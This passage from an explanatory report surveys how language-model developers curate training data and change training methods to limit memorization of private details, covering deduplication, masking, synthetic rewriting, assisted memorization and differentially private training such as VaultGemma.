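This exact method misses copies that differ every few words, such as pages that a computer has filled in from a template. For these, Lee and colleagues used an approximate method called MinHash. It treats each document as the set of all its runs of five tokens and estimates the overlap between two documents:

overlap = runs that both documents contain ÷ different runs in the two documents together

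Suppose the choir's notice has 104 tokens, and therefore 100 runs of five. If another website copies it and changes one token in the middle, five runs change. The two versions share 95 runs out of 105, an overlap of about 0.90.

Comparing these sets for every pair of documents would again be too slow. The program therefore uses a hash function, which turns each run into an arbitrary-looking number, and keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is equal to their overlap. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 such numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20, and treated two documents as a possible match if all the numbers in at least one group agreed. If the overlap is s, the probability of this is

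1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that the search flags two documents as a possible match is about 1 in 2,300 if their overlap is 0.5, 30 percent if it is 0.7 and 99.5 percent if it is 0.8. A slower, more precise comparison then checks each flagged pair, and the developer keeps one document from each cluster of matches.

If 200 websites copied the choir's notice in full, either method would cut them to about one copy. Neither would remove that last copy. Both would also miss the sentence giving Elena Marsh's number on two otherwise different pages, because it is much shorter than 50 tokens. Copies of a single article about Marie Curie would also shrink to one, but the many sentences in which people have stated her birthplace in their own words would remain. Deduplication therefore favours facts that many people have written about independently.

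Deduplication can also remove repetition that developers want. Lee and colleagues point out that a credit to a source often recurs across documents, so deleting the repeats could leave the model with the content but not the attribution. Deduplication would also reduce a national law reprinted on hundreds of websites to one copy, making it harder for the model to learn the exact wording.

### How much deduplication helps

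Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and deduplicated versions of C4, then generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near copies removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
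| Exact copies removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text at least as well overall as those trained on the original text. Deduplication also shrank the datasets by up to 19 percent, so training on them took less compute.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. The rate rose with roughly the cube of the number of copies. They also drew a million samples from each of two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, while the model trained on C4 with exact copies removed produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

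Later studies confirm that deduplication helps but often find a smaller benefit. Carlini and colleagues gave the same family of models a prefix test. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing exact copies cut the success rate by a factor of three, from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference, perhaps because the program had missed slightly different versions. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. A model writing without a prompt tends to produce its most repeated text, which is what deduplication targets, whereas a prefix test can also reveal passages the model would rarely produce unprompted.

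Biderman and colleagues found that the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile memorized only slightly less than those trained on the original. They suggest that training for one and a half passes over the smaller corpus may have offset the benefit, since each extra pass has much the same effect as an extra copy. Kandpal and colleagues had found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the amount of copied text.

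Deduplication that removes only exact copies leaves in place some of the repetition that causes memorization, because near-copies contribute to it too. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) trained four models on invented passages and altered versions of them. A version with 10 percent of its tokens replaced contributed 60 to 65 percent as much to memorization of the original as an exact copy did.

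*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that verbatim reproduction of pretraining text is an overrated threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. If so, cutting 200 copies of a notice to one would protect most of the people named in it. The argument is weaker for short details such as phone numbers.

### Masking personal information

Deduplication leaves one copy of a private detail, so developers also try to find such details and replace them with placeholders. To search a whole corpus, they mostly use patterns. A pattern for email addresses matches a username, an @ sign and a domain, and one for North American phone numbers matches ten digits in the usual arrangement.

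To reduce false matches, Subramani and colleagues added rules that check whether the area code exists, reject placeholders such as 123-456-7890 and look for nearby words suggesting a part number or a book's ISBN. Their program still flagged 1.28 million strings in the Pile as phone numbers without a country code, and they estimate that only 278,000 were real. One false match was 2147483647, a number common in computer code that begins with the area code for Dallas. Email addresses are easier to recognize, and about 77 percent of those matches were genuine. Detectors that use a language model are slightly more accurate, but Subramani and colleagues consider them far too slow for a pretraining corpus.

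The notice gives Elena Marsh's phone number with only seven digits, so a pattern that requires an area code would miss it. If the notice included the area code, a good pattern would change the sentence to "Elena Marsh's phone number is PHONE_NUMBER". Training would then teach the model to predict the placeholder, and the sentence would not make 555-0142 more probable than any other number. The sentence about Marie Curie would stay unchanged. A tool that masked every name and place would catch more personal information, but it would also reduce the Curie sentence to "NAME was born in PLACE".

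### Filtering by quality

Quality filters remove spam, garbled pages and other text that developers expect to make the model worse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained on RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus of heavily filtered and deduplicated web pages, were better than models trained on some hand-picked collections. That result gave developers less reason to think they needed carefully chosen sources.

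These filters affect privacy mostly by accident. A filter might discard the choir's notice because it is short and consists largely of names and numbers, but it might discard the by-law's table of fees for the same reason. It would probably keep a well-written newspaper article that included Elena Marsh's home address, and it would normally keep an article about Marie Curie.

### Replacing sensitive text

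Some records are useful mainly for what they have in common. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes may want it to learn how doctors describe illness without memorizing anything about a particular patient. Deleting the notes would remove those descriptions too, but the hospital could have another language model rewrite the notes before training.

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, measured how much still leaks. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 canary records. Each canary listed an invented drug, such as "Mabsartinib", and appeared between 1 and 64 times. They then fine-tuned two open models on versions of this collection. To test a model, they gave it a canary record up to the drug name and ranked the planted name against 6,300 other invented names. The table shows how often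 the planted name ranked first.

| Records used for fine-tuning | 4 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 73% |
| Names, addresses and other identifiers masked | 87% | 68% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5, with rare details replaced | 5% | 1% |

Masking barely helped because the program looked for identifiers, and a drug name is not one. This result is weak evidence of how well masking would protect a phone number, which such programs do look for. But the name of a rare drug can reveal a patient's illness to anyone who knows who the patient is.

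The result for plain rewriting is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to preserve every medical fact, and in their worked example it kept the drug as well as the patient's name, address and social security number. But the test used the wording of the original record, which the model being tested had not trained on, so some of the improvement may reflect a harder test. In *Hubble*, models could still supply personal information from biographies they had seen only in paraphrase.

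Replacing rare details removes the secret itself. In the same example, the rewriting model changed the patient's name from Lenora Daugherty to Melissa Hart, gave her a new address and date of birth, and removed the invented drug. Models fine-tuned on the rewritten records predicted unseen records nearly as well as models trained on the originals. Most of the remaining risk came from isolated failures by the rewriting model. Among the canaries with 16 copies, the smaller fine-tuned model had a 0.5 percent chance of producing one of the drug names and about a 1 in 100 billion chance of producing the next most likely one.

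The choice of rewriting model also matters. When a small open model did the rewriting, the planted name still came first for 24 percent of canaries in the smaller target model, compared with 5 percent when GPT-5.5 did it. Rewriting also requires running a language model over every record, which is manageable for a hospital's notes but much harder for trillions of tokens of web text.

This method is poorly suited to text that should teach a model facts. In one of the examples, GPT-5.5 replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. That may be acceptable in a record that nobody will consult, but the same instruction could change the fees in the town's by-law, because they are rare too. It would give Elena Marsh a different name and number, as she would want, but it might also change Marie Curie's birthplace.

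### What developers document

Developers of open corpora usually publish their data and methods, so others can check which steps they took. Shilov and colleagues report that both near-identical documents and exact repeats of 50 tokens or more were removed from RefinedWeb and from MADLAD-400, a multilingual corpus. Repeated documents and paragraphs were removed from Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models. For SlimPajama, only near-identical documents were removed, but this still eliminated 49.6 percent of the original data.

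Corpus developers differ more in how they treat personal information. According to Subramani and colleagues, Dolma's makers masked it with an earlier set of patterns. Almost nothing that the phone pattern in that set flagged in the Pile was a phone number. In FineWeb, a 2024 corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, Hugging Face masked email addresses and public IP addresses but left phone numbers unmasked because of false matches. Elena Marsh's number would therefore have survived that step even if it had included its area code. The Apertus team masked email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers.

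Leading commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) says the company filters data to reduce personal information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) mentions deduplication and classification, and says the company's web crawler follows robots.txt. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) lists deduplication, respect for robots.txt, and filtering for safety and quality.

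These statements name types of processing but omit the detail needed to judge how well it works, such as which kinds of personal information the filters cover and how many instances they miss. OpenAI has also released a detector called Privacy Filter, which Zhao and colleagues used for the masking in their experiment. Outsiders can test it, but they can't tell from it which text went into any particular model.

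The gap dates back to at least 2022, when *GPT-NeoX-20B*, a report on an open model, surveyed the larger language models known at the time. With two exceptions, their developers had either deduplicated the training data or described it too vaguely for readers to tell whether they had.

### Removing a whole subject

Some of the clearest results from curation concern a different problem, keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a second program to review flagged documents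 in the final stage of training and restore harmless ones.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about the subject, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, because the knowledge is still in the weights. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

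Private details are harder to remove because they don't belong to a single subject. Documents about dangerous viruses share a technical vocabulary, so searching for a list of words finds most of them. The choir's notice is about rehearsals, and nothing in its vocabulary distinguishes it from thousands of harmless notices. Removing too much was also less of a problem for O'Brien and colleagues, because losing some ordinary biology did little harm to the model's other abilities. A developer who removed every document that named a person would lose most documents about history, including those about Marie Curie.

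The two tasks also differ in how much damage a missed document can do. Expertise in virology depends on many documents, so a model trained on the few that a filter misses may learn very little. But a single document can contain a person's whole phone number. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, so a filter that found 99 percent of them would still leave about 126,000. A model would memorize only some of these, but each memorized address could expose a real person.

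### The case for curation

A model cannot memorize a private detail from a corpus that does not contain it in any form. Without a source for Elena Marsh's number, the model can only guess its digits. Before the two models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were fine-tuned on the patient records, neither ranked any planted drug name first, and their average rankings were close to chance.

This protection holds however someone uses the model. A stalker could try millions of prompts, read the weights or fine-tune the model on other people's phone numbers, and none of this would recover digits that were never in its training data. It therefore suits models whose weights anyone can download. It also covers every later model that a developer trains on the same corpus.

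Curation can also have few drawbacks. Deduplication reduces the computation needed for training and does not generally make models worse. Masking a correctly identified phone number removes almost no useful knowledge. Even the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used, which included a second program to review flagged documents, took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

Curation is also easier to check than most alternatives, because a developer can search training data for specific text and nobody can yet search a model's weights that way. If Elena Marsh told a developer which number to look for, the developer could search the entire corpus for it, in several formats, before training began.

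## Why do private details survive curation?

Developers can search the training data for a specific private detail, such as Elena Marsh's phone number, 555-0142, only if they know to look for it. Marsh probably doesn't know that her number is in the data, and developers can't ask everyone who might be mentioned in trillions of words. They therefore rely on programs that look for personal information in general, and these programs make mistakes. Even when a detail is correctly deleted, the model may still learn it from a near copy or from data added after curation.

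### Missed details and false alarms

A detector can flag harmless text or miss private details. To estimate the false alarms from their program, Subramani and colleagues checked 250 detections of each type by hand. They then used the share that were genuine to estimate how many of all the program's detections in the Pile were real.

| Type | Flagged | Probably real | False alarms for each real item |
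|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.39 million | 12.62 million | 0.3 |
| IP addresses | 7.80 million | 4.41 million | 0.8 |
| Phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 3.6 |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 4.9 |

A developer who masked every flagged phone number would spoil more than three other numbers for each real one.

The study did not measure how many details the program missed, because people would have had to read a very large sample of ordinary documents, exposing them to the private details inside. If we assume the program finds 95 percent of email addresses, then roughly 660,000 remain in the corpus after it masks the 12.62 million it found. Some addresses recur, so these belong to a smaller number of people. But even at a leak rate of 1 percent, the lower of the two rates from early 2026, a model could complete about 7,000 of those occurrences.

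In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran Presidio, a free masking tool from Microsoft, on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details and measured what it missed. It masked every email address and 99 percent of phone numbers, but only 62 percent of locations. It sometimes missed street addresses and ZIP codes. It caught all the dates it was meant to catch, but for each of them it also masked between six and seven other expressions, including quantities of medication.

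Presidio raised almost no false alarms on phone numbers in conversations with doctors, whereas most of the phone numbers flagged in the Pile were false alarms. The difference probably comes from the text as much as from the detection tools, because conversations with doctors contain few ten-digit constants from computer code. Developers therefore can't rely on an accuracy figure measured on a different corpus. Subramani and colleagues suggest using different rules for different parts of a corpus. Ten digits in a page of contact details are more likely to be a phone number than ten digits in source code.

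### Details that only context makes private

Better pattern matching would not settle which real details to remove, because the same words can describe something a person chose to make public or something that leaked. Elena Marsh could be a plumber who posted her number to find customers. "Tom Hale was treated for depression in 2019" could describe a footballer who wrote a book about it or a teacher whose medical file leaked.

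A developer can mask every phone number. This protects Elena Marsh, though a plumber who advertises for customers loses a little publicity. Masking every name, illness, job and home town would remove far more useful information, since much of history and the news consists of such details.

Some text also identifies a person without containing anything a detector looks for. Furukawa and Oprea distinguish direct identifiers, such as a passport number, from indirect ones, such as a date or place of birth, which identify someone only in combination. A short combination can be enough. In a town of 20,000 people whose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, residents have about 29,200 possible dates of birth, so each shares theirs with fewer than one other resident on average. Adding the person's sex or street will usually leave a single candidate.

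The medical questions that Furukawa and Oprea used came from Reddit. The original posts contained no explicit identifiers, but they often gave the writer's age, height, weight, habits and medical history, which might be enough for a colleague or relative to recognize the writer. Similarly, the choir's newsletter might report that "our tallest alto is back in hospital after her fall at the spring concert". That sentence has no name, number or date to mask, but everyone in the choir would know who she is.

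A developer could filter by source instead of by sentence, leaving out known leaks, medical forums and the newsletters of small clubs. This removes details that no pattern would catch, but it also removes everything else on those pages, and it misses copies on other sites that don't name the source. Developers can also remove indirect identifiers by rewriting records and replacing their rare details, but this can change facts that matter, as the example of the replaced cancer drug showed.

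### Near copies

Deduplication depends on a rule for when two passages count as the same. Shilov and colleagues looked for near copies of the repeated passages in the Pile. Almost 30 percent of these passages had at least one other version that differed by four tokens or fewer. Ten percent had as many near copies as exact ones, so counting only exact copies of them misses half of the repetition.

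Near copies are easy to produce by accident. Suppose the choir sends out a 104-token notice containing Elena Marsh's phone number every term, changing four evenly spaced tokens each time to update the dates and times. No two versions share a run of 50 tokens, so exact deduplication keeps them all. Approximate deduplication usually misses them too. Each changed token alters five of the notice's 100 five-token runs, so two versions share 80 of the 120 distinct runs they contain between them, an overlap of about 0.67. With the settings of Lee and colleagues, the chance of flagging such a pair is only 13 percent.

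In the experiment with invented text hidden in books, altered copies added to one another's effect, but much less than exact copies did. The detection score was 0.59 for a single copy, 0.90 for ten exact copies, and 0.68 for ten versions that each had 32 tokens replaced. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), a summary of the team's later work, reports that even sequences with half their content changed contribute to memorization.

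### Completing text that developers removed

The same problem affects deliberate deletion. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer removes a passage and retrains the model from scratch. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and collected the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The largest model did so about 176,000 times.

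Next, they deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained new models on what was left. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted passages.

Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for text similar to a random sample of these surviving passages, and found a near copy of every one. They then tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage. After this filter, the new models completed only about 1 percent of the passages, and a larger share of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

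This is partly good news for Elena Marsh, since the team found no case of a model inventing a deleted passage. But it is hard to find every form of her number. A search for "555-0142" misses "555 0142", "555.0142" and "five five five, oh one four two".

Models can learn a text by combining altered copies of it. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have trained on, including part of a newspaper article. They generated up to 2,000 altered versions of each text and fine-tuned existing models only on these. When they replaced about half the tokens in each version at random, even a model with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce one of the original texts word for word. Models also generally learned the original when letters were randomly switched between upper and lower case, although this breaks the text into very different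 tokens. They mostly failed to learn it when the text was cut into short chunks. Larger models tended to do better in all these tests.

No ordinary corpus contains 2,000 scrambled versions of a choir notice, so the experiment shows what is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. The practical way to find a known phone number is to search a copy of the corpus with spaces and punctuation removed. This finds most written forms of the number, along with some longer numbers that contain the same seven digits. It doesn't help with details that nobody has thought to look for.

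### How one person's data affects another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) that a person's privacy risk depends on other people's data as well as their own. Curation usually doesn't account for this because it treats each detail separately.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. They inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection, each exactly once. To see what the model had memorized, they prompted it with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text and searched its output for the addresses. They repeated this test after every tenth of training to follow individual addresses over time.

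Some addresses appeared in the model's output soon after it had trained on them. Others appeared only later, without the model training on them again. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed. Late in training, it was more common than immediate memorization. They saw similar trends with newer models.

The trigger was usually later text that resembled the address. Across five runs, the team identified 177 cases of assisted memorization. They went back to the point before each address surfaced, removed the upcoming training text that contained the names in the address, and repeated that stretch of training. Only 10 of the 177 addresses still appeared. So if a model has trained on elena.marsh@gmail.com but doesn't reproduce it, later training on another Elena's address might cause it to.

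Time alone does not explain this. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the later text with new, randomly chosen text seven times for each of four addresses. The address surfaced in about 36 percent of the trials on average.

Borkar and colleagues then tested what happens when more people contribute their data. They divided the addresses into ten equal groups and built ten datasets, the first containing one group, the second two, and the last all ten. They fine-tuned a new model on each dataset for three passes. With random sampling, the model trained on half the addresses reproduced 57, and the model trained on all of them reproduced 283, about five times as many.

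Part of that increase came from addresses that had been in the training data all along. The model trained on the full set leaked about 7.5 times as many addresses from the first group as the model trained on that group alone. Adding other people's addresses increased the leaks in 41 of 45 such comparisons. A likely reason is that training on many similar addresses makes a model produce addresses more often and complete them more accurately.

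If other people's addresses make Elena Marsh's easier to extract, masking most of them may help protect hers even if the detector misses it. This is a reason to mask thoroughly, even when the masking is imperfect.

Removing some addresses from the training data can, however, expose others. In the last set of experiments, the researchers deleted every address that the model had produced, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts with greedy decoding. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first one had not. The researchers deleted those too and kept repeating the process, and after four rounds the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

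To check whether chance differences between training runs could explain this, the team trained five more models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion leaked more new addresses than those trained without one. Like the addresses that leaked at the start, the newly exposed ones had been unusually easy for the first model to predict, so they seem to have been close to leaking from the beginning.

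The results on adding and removing addresses are compatible, because having fewer addresses in the data can lower the total number of leaks while changing whose addresses leak. When a developer deletes someone's address at their request, that person may be better protected, but the model may start leaking a stranger's address.

These experiments used one type of personal information, inserted artificially into a small dataset, so the size of the effects could be quite different in pretraining. They do suggest that a developer testing a curated model should check everyone's details again after each deletion, including those that did not leak before. The developer should also vary the prompts, since new ones might reveal addresses that the old ones did not.

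### What later training brings back

A passage can also seem to disappear from a model during pretraining and then return. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked text that two open models had trained on only once, early in pretraining. They chose passages that are hard to compress, because sensitive details tend to appear in such text. The models never memorized the vast majority of these passages. For the rest, the accuracy of the models' continuations rose and fell at later checkpoints but did not generally decline. The models reproduced some passages almost correctly several thousand steps after a checkpoint where those passages had looked unmemorized. Adding random noise to the weights could also reveal such passages.

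Near copies may explain part of this. The examples in Duan and colleagues' paper include an automatic chat room message and a website's legal disclaimer, and many similar ones appear on the web. The team excluded passages that shared a run of 30 tokens or more with other text, but the choir's notices would have passed that check because their changes are evenly spaced. Still, a developer who sees no leak at the end of pretraining can't be sure that later training won't produce one. Duan and colleagues propose testing how well the model predicts a passage instead of relying only on the text it generates.

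Fine-tuning is the more obvious risk because it adds data that was not covered when the pretraining corpus was curated. Furukawa and Oprea ran an experiment with invented patients, each of whom appeared in fewer than three conversations on average. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the conversations for five passes, then gave it only a patient's name and let it make 50 guesses at the email address. The correct address was among the guesses for 15.9 percent of patients, compared with 7.9 percent before fine-tuning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that Google let customers fine-tune, the figure rose from 5.5 to 13.2 percent. Dates of birth hardly leaked when the researchers supplied only the name.

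Results on real hospital records are more mixed. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* fine-tuned models on about 26,000 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task that does not require patients' names. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91 in a model with 1 billion parameters, but lowered it from 83 to 48 in one with 8 billion. Before fine-tuning, the models were presumably guessing common names, since the records are private.

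Deduplication may be of limited use for such records. In the smaller model, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers increased the learning rate about tenfold. The researchers suspect that a name's surroundings and its relevance to the task matter more.

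Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to examine closely, so a more precise remedy is possible. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained a program to predict which passages a model will memorize, based on how far each passage can be compressed, how well the model already predicts it, and how much a single training step on it would improve the model's prediction. After learning from one earlier fine-tuning run, the program can rank new data before any training on it.

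The researchers removed the riskiest 10 percent of passages from five datasets and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Memorization fell by 50 percent on computer code and 41 percent on chatbot conversations, and it almost disappeared on web pages, books and mathematical text. Removing a random 10 percent changed memorization by 7 percent or less.

The method was weakest on conversations, where people are especially likely to disclose personal information. With one model, checking the top 1 percent of the ranking found 95 percent of the memorized passages in web text but only 7 percent of those in conversations. A passage also counted as memorized only if the model reproduced 50 tokens exactly, so a customer's message would not count if the model garbled the wording but got the phone number right.

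### Guesses about people

A model can also produce a private fact that appears nowhere in its training data. Suppose Elena Marsh writes online that the last ferry made her late for choir again and that she still has 40 exam papers to mark. A reader could guess that she is a teacher who lives across the water from the rehearsal room. A language model may be able to make the same guess, because it has learned what ferries, choirs and exams usually indicate about a person. No filter would remove that general knowledge, and few developers would want to remove it.

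Furukawa and Oprea's experiment shows a simple form of such guessing. Before fine-tuning, the model could not have memorized anything about the invented patients, but given a name and 50 attempts, it found the right city for 11 percent of them. The researchers had left out New York and Los Angeles because the model guessed those for almost everyone. These are weak guesses based on a name alone. Furukawa and Oprea also point to recent work in which language models identified anonymous writers from clues scattered through large collections of text.

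In *Beyond Disclosure*, a legal analysis, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue that guesses can cause as much harm as leaks. They imagine a cancer survivor whose country's law lets people withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor discusses a fear of relapse with a chatbot that keeps notes on its users, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

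In this hypothetical example, the information comes from the chatbot's notes, not from its weights, so even a perfectly clean training corpus would have made no difference.

### The cost of stricter filters

More aggressive filtering can reduce most of these failures, but it also removes more useful text. The five-token filter that Liu and colleagues used is an extreme case. It deletes any stretch of text that shares even a phrase as ordinary as "at the end of the" with a passage on the list.

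Masking every string flagged as a phone number in the Pile would also mask about a million strings that aren't phone numbers. These are a tiny part of the corpus's 383 billion tokens, but masking them would damage text that depends on an exact number, such as a constant in a computer program.

Furukawa and Oprea found that masking made a fine-tuned model only slightly worse on standard measures of text quality, but much worse on tasks that required personal information, such as writing to a doctor with details the user had just supplied. The model trained on masked records put placeholders such as PERSON in 35.7 percent of its medical replies and 15.2 percent of its legal ones, while a model trained on unmasked records never did. Some placeholders were also the wrong kind, because Presidio had labelled clinics and law firms as people. Replacing real names with realistic invented ones would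 probably avoid this problem, but it would put false statements into the training data.

Removing the passages that a model is most likely to memorize seems to harm the model less. In the experiment by Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, removing 10 percent of the data made the models at most 1.6 percent worse at predicting new text of the same kind, and changed their scores on five standard tests by at most 1.7 percentage points. However, those tests cover common sense, reading and elementary science, so they would not show whether a model had lost a rare fact.

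Rare facts are the most likely to be lost through filtering errors. A strict filter could easily mistake the fees and dates in a small town's by-law for personal information and remove them, and no other page in the corpus would contain them.

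## Can a different training method keep private details out?

Besides curating the text a model learns from, developers can change how it learns, so that private details the filters missed leave less of a trace in the weights. Researchers have tested several such methods, including differentially private training, the goldfish loss and memorization sinks. These methods differ in what the developer must specify about the data, which matters because developers usually don't know where the private details are.

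### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. It applies to training procedures that involve chance, so that the same corpus could produce many different models. Imagine training once on a corpus and once on the same corpus with one record blanked out. The procedure is differentially private if, for any record and any outcome,

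chance of the outcome with the record ≤ exp(ε) × chance without it + δ

The limit also holds when the two chances are swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets how strict the limit is, and smaller values protect more. Delta (δ) is a tiny extra chance that the limit allows, which makes it easier to achieve. The outcome can be anything that happens with the finished model, including a stranger extracting a phone number from it.

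Suppose ε is 2 and the choir's notice is one record. If the model is trained without the notice, a stalker can only guess Elena Marsh's seven digits, and one guess has a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, training on the notice can raise that chance to at most about 1 in 1.35 million. With a thousand guesses, the stalker's chance is at most about 1 in 1,350. These limits hold whatever prompts the stalker uses, even if the stalker can read the weights.

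The same limit does less to hide whether the notice was in the corpus at all. Someone who thought there was an even chance that it was could be up to 88 percent sure after examining the model. The limit also weakens quickly as ε grows. When ε is 16, which some researchers use, exp(ε) is about 8.9 million, and the formula would allow the stalker an 89 percent chance of being right on the first guess. The real chance may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a leak.

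The standard method is a modified form of ordinary training called DP-SGD. An ordinary update averages the gradients of a batch of records, where a record's gradient is the change it calls for in the weights. DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of records at random.
2. Calculate each record's gradient separately and clip it, which means shrinking it if it is longer than a fixed length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to C to the total for every weight.
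4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

With C set to 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 10 to a tenth of its size and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Without clipping, a page that the model predicts very badly could change the weights so much that the noise would not hide its effect. After clipping, one record's contribution is roughly the same size as the noise, while a pattern that thousands of records share adds up to much more. The random batches also help because nobody can tell which updates used a given record. A separate calculation adds up the privacy lost over all the updates to give ε.

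The training program needs to know where each record begins and ends, but it does not need to know which records are private.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training program made these sequences by joining short documents and splitting long ones, so a notice like the choir's would have shared a sequence with other pages.

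The model was trained on the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens as Google's earlier Gemma 2, with the same filters for certain personal information. Training took 100,000 updates, averaging about 518,000 sequences each. Large batches spread the noise over more records. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

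To test for memorization, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. The model never produced the next 50 tokens, even when the test allowed for differences of up to 10 percent. Every other Gemma model in the comparison showed some memorization.

The model is also much less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. The table shows its scores on three standard tests, with GPT-2 from 2019 for comparison.

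| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap probably comes from the older Gemma 2 design it follows rather than its training method. But the largest drop is in trivia, where the model has to know individual facts.

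### Secrets that appear in several records

The guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If a phone number appears in k sequences, the simplest way to extend the guarantee is to apply the limit k times, which changes the factor from exp(ε) to exp(kε). The table shows what this allows for a seven-digit number when ε is 2.

| Sequences with the number | Factor | Highest chance of a correct first guess |
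|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.35 million |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 183,000 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 12% |
| 9 | 66 million | No limit |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report that their training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and that the privacy guarantee counts each repeat as a separate record. The guarantee does not ensure any protection for a leaked number that appears on 200 websites. More generally, Sinha and McKenna say that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in a single sequence, but can usually provide one that appears in many.

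An outside test found that VaultGemma had memorized some repeated text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi point out in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's random sample consisted mostly of text that probably appeared once, which models rarely memorize. They instead used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9 percent for a Gemma 2 model twice as large. One of the passages was a code of random-looking characters, which the model could hardly have guessed. Outsiders cannot check how often these passages appeared in Google's corpus, but the result is consistent with a privacy guarantee that weakens with each copy of a passage.

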